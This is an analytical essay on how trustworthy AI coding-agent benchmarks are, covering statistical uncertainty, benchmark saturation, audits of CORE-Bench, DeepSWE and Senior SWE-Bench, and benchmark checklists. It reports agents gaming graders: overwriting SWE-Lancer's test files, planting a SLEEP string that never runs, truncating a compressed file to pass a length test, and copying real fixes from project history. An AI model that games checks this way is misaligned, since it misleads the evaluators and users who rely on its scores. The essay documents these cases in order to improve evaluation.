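Suppose assistant A solves 410 of 500 tasks and assistant B solves 395, a gap of 3 percentage points. If A alone solves 25 tasks and B alone solves 10, the standard error of the gap is 1.2 points and the gap is statistically significant. If A alone solves 65 and B alone solves 50, the gap is the same but the standard error is 2.1 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Readers can't tell these cases apart when developers publish only total scores.

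Rerunning the benchmark removes only some of the uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates *prediction noise*, which comes from a model's random answers, from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of tasks. Repeated runs reduce prediction noise, the only kind that matters for the claim that a system solves these particular tasks. The claim that it would solve similar tasks is also subject to data noise, which more runs don't reduce. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks, four attempts per task halve the variance of the score, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds.

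The simple formula also underestimates the standard error when tasks come in related groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error three times as large. Coding tasks from the same project could be related in the same way.

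Error bars don't cover differences in the test set-up. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and the fewest computing resources. A significant result also means little if someone picked it from many comparisons. Twenty equally good systems form 190 pairs, and at the 5% significance level, about nine or ten would seem to differ by luck.

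### What near-perfect scores revealed about CORE-Bench

As scores approach 100%, the gaps between the best systems become too small to distinguish from chance. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) points out that this saturation can be good news. If the tasks are sound and every leading system has mastered them, the high scores are correct. Saturation becomes a problem when people keep using the benchmark to rank those systems.

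In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied what a saturated benchmark is still useful for. Their example, CORE-Bench, tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. The agent receives a paper's code and data, and must get the code running and answer questions about the output. The hardest level has 45 tasks, in which the agent gets no set-up instructions beyond the project's README.

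After one entry came close to the maximum, the team used a language model to search the records of the agents' work and then checked the suspicious cases by hand. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, including four tasks with both, so 31 of the 45 were affected. One question asked for the highest value on a chart's axis, but the answer key had the lowest. Another asked for the label of a blue line, which an agent could guess from the plotting software's default colour order without running the paper's code.

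Nadgir and colleagues argue that many such faults appear only once agents are strong. Earlier agents often failed because they could not install compatible versions of the required software, so they never got far enough to take a shortcut or have a correct answer rejected. In one task, the benchmark's builders had run the code three times and got the same answer each time. After several agents failed the task without any visible mistake, the builders ran the code twice more and found that the answer could change.

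This argument is convincing for faults that depend on running the code. It is less convincing for the chart question, since a careful reader could have caught the wrong key before any agent attempted the task. OpenAI's reviewers found many defective tasks in SWE-bench in 2024, when the best systems solved only a fifth of the benchmark. Strong agents are still useful alongside such a review, because they rarely fail valid tasks, so a large share of their recorded failures are grading errors.

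The team removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added 10, which left 39. Scores stayed near the maximum, with the best agent solving all 39 tasks and the next four solving 38. To see whether this success carried over, the team also built 19 tasks, mostly from fields the original did not cover, such as physics and engineering. Twelve agents solved between 84% and 100% of them. This is some evidence against narrow tuning to the original fields, though the new tasks have the same format.

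Both sets are too small to show that the top agents are equally good. The saturation test that Nadgir and colleagues use also replaces the number of tasks with its square root, so 39 tasks count as about six. By that standard, even a 12-point gap at the top of the main set would not distinguish two agents. But a one-task lead would be inconclusive by any standard, so the main set is saturated at the top.

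### Retiring a benchmark or repairing it

The usual response to saturation is to replace the benchmark with a harder one, as when MMLU-Pro replaced MMLU. This is necessary for ranking the leading systems, because a test they all pass can't show which is best. Replacement also makes sense when the benchmark covers the wrong thing, since fixing the grading won't solve that.

Nadgir and colleagues argue that replacement throws away useful information, because systems with the same accuracy can differ in other ways. On the repaired CORE-Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. Two scaffolds running Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 82.1% but got different results on 12 of the 39 tasks. The team also ran five agents five more times and asked them how confident they were. The agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average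 confidence of 32%. Their confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it would not help a user decide which answers to check.

Developers can also use old benchmarks to detect declines in performance. GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher on the repaired CORE-Bench with one version of the Codex scaffold than with a later version, which ran fewer commands and wrote much less. A company that reruns an old benchmark after every update would notice such a drop at once.

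A benchmark is also worth keeping if it still separates weaker systems. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that the scores of 11 systems ranged from 87.2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 99.4% for the best system, which is useful to a buyer looking for a cheap model. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, the same systems range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but each task is worth 2 points and the order can change. Gemini 3.8 Flash leads Claude Sonnet 5 by 94.9% to 93.2% on the full set but trails it by 58.8% to 88.2% on the hard subset.

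High accuracy also doesn't show how much an agent helps its users. In a study by Nadgir and colleagues, five of the researchers reproduced results from 20 papers, with and without an agent, in random order. Working by hand took 2.1 times as long, and the true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 manual attempts hit the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. The result is promising, but it covers one kind of work and only five participants, who knew what the study was for.

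Repair takes expert time, and a repaired public benchmark is still exposed to contamination, but replacing it is also risky. If many faults are discovered only when strong agents reach them, a new and harder benchmark will contain undiscovered faults while people use it to rank the leading systems. Evaluators can reduce that risk by using the old benchmark alongside the new one and by publishing what they learn about each task. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks when it withdrew support for SWE-bench Verified and then for SWE-Bench Pro. With those verdicts, anyone could have recalculated the old scores on the sound tasks alone.

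## The criteria a benchmark must meet

Most of the faults auditors found in the SWE-bench family and in CORE-Bench suggest a check the builders could have made. These checks form nine criteria. A benchmark can be useful without meeting all nine, because a modest claim requires fewer of them than an ambitious one. For each criterion, the table lists the weakest of the four claims that requires it.

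| Criterion | Weakest claim that needs it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A grader with measured error rates | It solved these tasks | A false acceptance counts an unsolved task as solved |
| A ceiling shown to be reachable | It solved these tasks | Failure on an impossible task says nothing about the system |
| A declared scaffold | It solved these tasks | The score belongs to a model and scaffold together |
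| Upkeep, with version numbers | It solved these tasks | Repairs change which tasks the score refers to |
| Checks for leakage | It solved these tasks (runtime leakage); it would solve similar ones (contamination) | A system may have found or remembered the answer |
| A statement of uncertainty | It would solve similar tasks | Another set of tasks would give another score |
| Tasks sampled from a described pool | It would solve similar tasks | Otherwise nobody knows what "similar" means |
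| A stated construct that the tasks cover | It has a general ability | Readers cannot look for gaps in an undefined ability |
| Evidence against an outside criterion | It is useful | Accepted answers may not help anyone |

Stronger claims usually have to meet the criteria for weaker claims as well. Claims about usefulness are a partial exception, since a company doesn't have to define software engineering to show that a system repairs the company's code well.

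The reference solution should pass every task, and an empty submission should pass none. Builders can check this with little effort, and should run both through the same scaffold as the systems under test. Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* describes a run of SWE-bench in which the scaffold, OpenHands, edited a copy of the code in one folder while the tests used the installed code in another, so the model's changes were never tested. A reference fix submitted the same way would also have failed, which would have exposed the problem immediately.

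### The published checklists

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has two main conditions. *Task validity* means that a system can solve a task if and only if it has the ability in question. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the attempt succeeded. A third part covers reporting. When the team applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

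| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some requests are impossible, and leaving the booking unchanged counts as success | An agent that does nothing passes 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Random tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Scores about 31 points too high |
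| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |

An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the same airline tasks, less than the agent that did nothing. SWE-Lancer locked its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent can list the archive's contents and replace them without the password.

Zhu and colleagues also give each benchmark an average score, with one point for each item it meets. This average is a poor guide to quality because some items matter much more than others. Isolating the tests is only one item, but SWE-Lancer's failure to do so was enough to let an agent get a perfect score without solving any tasks.

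Bean and colleagues start earlier, with the construct. They ask builders to define it, exclude whatever is irrelevant to it, choose representative tasks, prepare for contamination, use proper statistics and justify their claim to validity in writing. Berndt and colleagues want evidence that several measures of a construct are consistent with one another and predict related outcomes. They also object that benchmarks describe their tasks in incompatible ways. For example, SWE-Bench Pro has a yes-or-no flag for hard tasks, while Terminal-Bench estimates how long an expert would need, so readers cannot compare results by difficulty across the two.

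Ganhotra focuses more on whoever publishes the score, and proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail should state how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the builders did about leakage and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher should also report a separate score for that part. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it noted that laboratories had seen evidence of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro, and Anthropic included a similar footnote when it launched Claude Opus 4.7. A second score on the unaffected tasks would show readers how much memorization affects the result.

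The lists conflict in places. Zhu and colleagues ask for open data and grading software, but also for protection against contamination. Ganhotra's trail would reveal details that the hidden tests require. Anything published this way helps outsiders check the benchmark but may also end up in a model's training data.

Zhu and colleagues also disagree with newer work about whether a test should stay fixed. They want the environment frozen at release, which would have prevented OSWorld's broken tasks. *TestJack* argues that fixed tests cannot evaluate agents that adapt to them, and describes a system that writes new tests for each submission. But scores are not comparable if one model takes 20 tests in March and another takes 40 in June. Version numbers solve most of this problem if the builders keep the tests fixed within each version and regrade every system when the tests change.

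A third conflict is over how much the instructions should specify. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist tells builders to state their assumptions, such as tool versions and answer formats. Builders who want to test whether a system can work out what a user needs would deliberately leave some of these out. The right choice depends on the construct, which is a good reason to define it before writing the instructions.

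### Which items have improved a benchmark

Only some of these items have before-and-after evidence. Zhu and colleagues repaired one benchmark, CVE-Bench, which several of them had helped to build and in which agents attack vulnerable web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent adds a SLEEP command to a database query and infers information from how long the reply takes. The grader only checked whether the word appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by writing SLEEP somewhere it would never run. In another, the agent had to make the application contact a forbidden server, but it could also pass by contacting the server directly. Cybersecurity experts confirmed that repairing the flaws reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

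Good evidence also supports better tests. Yu and colleagues added tests and corrected software, which changed 40.9% of the places on the SWE-bench Lite leaderboard. Repairing the instructions made most of the previously unsolved tasks in that part of SWE-Bench Pro solvable, and sealing the environments changed rankings in Cursor's runs.

Reporting uncertainty does not change a benchmark, but it prevents people from misreading the results. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared 29 pairs of leading entries on SWE-bench Verified and could not distinguish between the entries in any pair. The top two had each solved 396 tasks, and six more were within 14 tasks of them. The argument for requiring a benchmark to state the construct it measures is logical rather than experimental.

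Maintaining a benchmark need not take much work. For *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark of conversations between users and coding agents, reading the records after each batch of runs and adding rules for any new kind of failure takes about one person-day. A model then checks every run against 13 items, such as whether the agent used a fix from the project's later history. *UserSWE* separates suspicious conduct from an untrustworthy score. If an agent tries to look up the answer and a block stops it, *UserSWE* records the attempt but keeps the score.

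### Private benchmarks

Secrecy keeps tasks out of training data, but readers then have to trust whoever holds them. In the best-known case, Epoch AI built FrontierMath and kept most of the problems unpublished. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, when earlier models had managed about 2%. Epoch AI disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on this material, and that Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to some problems. It also admitted that it should have told its contributors earlier.

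The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had tested a different version, probably with more computing time, and the set of problems had changed, so this result does not show that OpenAI cheated. But OpenAI could not prove that it hadn't. A developer that promises not to train on the problems but can read them could still choose between versions of a model by their scores, or collect more training data on the same topics.

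A held-out set helps because it limits how much access could explain. If the developer cannot see a share *h* of the answers and the overall score is *S*, the score on the held-out part is at least

$$1-\frac{1-S}{h}$$

OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath's top tier. If a fifth of that tier were held out, the model must have solved at least 90% of the held-out problems. A model scoring 25%, as o3 did, could have solved none of them, so readers would need to see the held-out score itself.

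In-house tests make the same difficulty worse, because the company that holds the tasks also sells the model. Ganhotra gives two examples besides OpenAI's internal coding test. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its own previous model on an internal coding evaluation, and Cursor announced Composer 2.5 with scores on its own CursorBench. These tests may be very good, because the companies see what their customers ask for and need accurate results for their own decisions. But the companies also choose which results to publish, and outsiders cannot check those results.

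A private test by a company that does not sell models removes part of that conflict of interest. Specific Labs, one such company, licensed private code from businesses for *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), with tasks such as calculating taxes and correcting bills. The best of eight systems, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, resolved 38.8%. But the test has only ten tasks, which each system tried eight times. If the tasks' success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the standard error of a system's score would be about 10 percentage points, and more attempts at the same tasks would hardly reduce it.

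SWE-Bench Pro offers a compromise, with tasks from 11 public projects, 12 held-out ones and 18 that belong to companies. Outsiders can audit the public part, and the builders can look for leakage by comparing scores across the three parts, as long as the parts are equally hard. Holders of a fully private benchmark could let an independent auditor inspect the tasks and publish the error rates. Neither arrangement lets everyone check every task, but both are much better than publishing only a score.

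### DeepSWE, criterion by criterion

Outsiders have been able to check DeepSWE in unusual detail, because Datacurve published the reference solutions along with everything else.

DeepSWE's stated construct is software engineering capability, particularly on long pieces of work. In the talk *DeepSWE*, Shi (2026), an engineer at Datacurve, explains that the 113 tasks come from people who know the projects well, often their maintainers. Instructions average 2,158 characters, about half the length of SWE-Bench Pro's, and the reference solutions average 668 lines. One task is to add a step to list slices in the programming language ABS, so that users can select every second item. The tasks come from 91 projects, so no single project has much weight, but all are active open-source projects with more than 500 stars on GitHub. Shi concedes that finding bugs and reorganizing code are underrepresented.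 The tasks therefore represent the work of adding features to popular projects reasonably well, but represent software engineering as a whole much less well.

Estimates of the grader's accuracy differ widely. Datacurve, relying on a model's verdicts, found 0.3% false acceptances and 1.1% false rejections, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026).

In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran each reference solution against its own tests, and all 113 failed. Kim found that the test machine lacked a piece of software. Once this was corrected, four solutions still failed, and they failed again when run alone. The cause could have been a bad task, an unreliable test or a change in other software since the release. The check took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar. Datacurve's next version removed unreliable tests and locked the versions of outside software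 on some tasks.

*TestJack* audited passing attempts and rejected 43.5% of them, which would lower the overall pass rate from 45.7% to 25.8%. The audit counted a failure on one of its new tests only if the reference solution passed that test and a second model agreed that the submission violated the instructions.

In one task, a compressed file had to be smaller than another version of it. The official tests compared only the lengths, and one submission cut off the end of the compressed file until it was short enough. This made the file useless, and no reviewer would accept the change. In the other example, the ABS slicing task, `a[::-1] = a` should reverse the list *a*. One submission copied items into the list while still reading from it, so [1, 2, 3] would become [1, 2, 1] instead of [3, 2, 1]. This is a bug, but some maintainers might merge the feature and fix this rare case later.

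Long tasks also give a system more chances to miss a requirement. If a submission has a 5% chance of violating each untested requirement, its chance of violating at least one of *k* such requirements is 1 − 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 10% for two requirements and 43% for eleven. This may partly explain why the same audit rejected only 7.6% of passing attempts on SWE-bench Verified, where most tasks are short.

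The 43.5% figure is uncertain. A lighter version of the audit, which reuses each new test on every submission for the same task, rejected 64.0% of DeepSWE's passing attempts, but the full version agreed with only half of those rejections. *TestJack* attributes this mainly to ambiguous instructions. Rajan's stricter review confirmed errors in only 0.9% of a different set of passing attempts. The true rate of serious errors is probably well above Datacurve's figure, but nobody can yet use these estimates to correct the scores.

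DeepSWE does better on leakage. Nobody has merged the solutions into the projects, and agents work without internet access. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), the benchmark also deletes any later project history and grades each change in a separate container, so that an agent cannot tamper with the testing software. Datacurve searched the original projects for similar changes and found none as of June 5. But contamination is a growing problem because the solutions have been public since May.

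All the systems on Datacurve's leaderboard use the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. Epoch AI adds that timeouts count as failures, while faults at the model's provider do not. These conditions are stated clearly, but the evidence that the scaffold suits every model equally well comes from a pilot on ten SWE-Bench Pro tasks, which Kim rightly considers too few.

The latest version is 1.1. These are some of its scores from June 2026:

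| Model and reasoning setting | Version 1 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, max | Not tested | 70% ± 4 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 70% | 67% ± 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 58% | 59% ± 2 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 56% | 52% ± 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, medium | 28% | 37% ± 2 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 9 points on the same tasks, so a DeepSWE score is hard to interpret without a version number. The margins of error come from four runs of the same tasks and don't account for chance in the choice of tasks. For a score of 70% on 113 tasks, that could widen the margin to as much as 8 points either way.

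Comparing systems task by task is more precise. In *Bad benchmarks and evals*, Luu compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 this way at the same reasoning setting, where they scored 67% and 54%. GPT-5.5 did better on 57 tasks, Opus 4.8 did better on 22, and they tied on 34. Two equally good systems would produce a split this uneven less than once in 1,000 times, so GPT-5.5 was very probably better at tasks of this kind, as these tests grade them. Fable 5's 3-point lead over GPT-5.5 is only weak evidence that Fable 5 is better.

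By November 2026, LLMReference's *DeepSWE 1.1* listed 32 models. The top score was 79.0%, which Meta reported for Muse Wonder Full in October, so the benchmark is not yet saturated. Because the entry does not record a scaffold, readers cannot tell whether the score is comparable with those on Datacurve's own leaderboard.

The single pass rate also doesn't show differences that matter to buyers. Shi reports that in about two thirds of the Claude runs his team examined, the model left out part of a multi-part request, such as supporting only one of two ways to call a function. GPT models were the least likely to miss a requirement. These findings could be more useful than the ranking to a developer who writes long, detailed requests.

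DeepSWE's weakest point is that no published study compares its scores with an outside criterion, such as what maintainers merge or how much time developers save. Luu thinks the ranking is implausible because it puts GPT-5.5 about level with Fable 5, which does not match Luu's experience. Such impressions are weak evidence, since the developers in METR's trial badly misjudged their own speed. Luu's other objection, that the tasks are not representative of Luu's work, is stronger. Rust is the only one of the benchmark's languages that Luu often uses agents for. The two models differed on four Rust tasks, and just one of those resembled anything Luu had done in the past year. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about which model would suit Luu's work.

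DeepSWE can show that a system solved its tasks only in a loose sense, because its tests check the main behaviour but may miss important faults. A wide gap in scores between models trained before the tasks were public is good evidence that they differ in ability on similar tasks, that is, adding new features to active open-source projects. The benchmark omits too much of software engineering to show general ability in the field. A high score is a reason to try a system to find out whether it is useful.

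### Senior SWE-Bench and the grading of taste

Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel AI, is meant to measure the code quality that DeepSWE leaves out. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* defines a "tasteful" solve as one that passes all the tests and meets standards for length, the project's usual practices and taste compared with an expert's solution. These criteria are sensible, but Luu shows that the grading is fragile.

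A solution fails if it is at least twice as long as the reference. In one task GLM-5.2 passed with 121 lines against a reference of 61, and one more line would have failed it. In another, the reference replaced a single line, and Claude Opus 4.7 failed although its code appears to do exactly the same thing, spread over several lines for readability. Luu suggests that a gradual penalty would be less arbitrary. With a reference of *R* lines and a solution of *N*, one candidate is

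$$\frac{2R^2}{R^2+N^2}$$

Under this formula, GLM-5.2's extra line would lower its length score from 0.405 to 0.400. Luu admits that this formula is arbitrary too, but a small difference in length would at least have only a small effect on the score.

The more serious problem is reliability. Luu had the original grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, regrade existing solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ten times. Its verdict on taste differed from the published one 23% of the time. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader, the number of tasteful solves fell by more than half. This evidence is strong because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of good taste.

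Snorkel AI (2026) updated the results in July. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied with 33 tasteful solves each, and Snorkel AI stressed that they were more than 4 points ahead of the rest. The three models had 13 solved tasks in common and solved 55 different tasks between them, so any two of them shared 19 solved tasks on average and disagreed on 28. The published percentages imply about 95 tasks in total. With that much disagreement, the gap between two models has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so a lead of 4 points could easily be luck.

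Luu's criticism that the results are not meaningful is fair for choosing among the leading models, but it goes too far for large gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a tasteful solve rate of 2.1%, and grading errors alone are unlikely to explain the gap between that and 35%. Cost is a better guide for choosing among the leaders, since Snorkel AI puts the output cost at $0.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.98 for Fable 5.

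### Testing assistants on a team's own work

A team choosing an assistant can avoid many of these problems by trying each one on the team's own work. It can list the changes its engineers finished in the past three months and draw 60 at random, because picking the interesting ones by hand would leave out the dull jobs an assistant might do most often. For each change, the team restores the code to its earlier state and checks that the tests fail on the old version and pass on the finished one.

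A benchmark must also keep the finished change out of the agent's reach. Superconductor's *Preventing agent cheating* describes a company's own coding benchmark in which some agents had used the real solution from the project's later history. The company cut off the history, blocked GitHub and ran the affected attempts again, and the ranking changed. Using private rather than public code reduces this risk, but an agent with access to the company's own servers could still find the solution there.

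Each assistant should run in the scaffold the engineers will use, and an engineer should answer any questions it asks. Reviewers then judge the changes without knowing who or what wrote them. Mixing in some human-written changes, as in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), helps the team find out how often the reviewers would reject a colleague's work. The team should also record the time people spend on instructions, review and corrections, along with the cost of the model.

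Sixty tasks are enough to detect only a large difference. If two assistants disagree on 20 of them, one has to win at least 15 of the 20, a gap of 17 percentage points across all sixty tasks, for the result to be significant at the usual level. If the split is closer, the team can reasonably choose the assistant that is cheaper or takes less time to check. It should repeat the test with newly finished work when the models or the work change.
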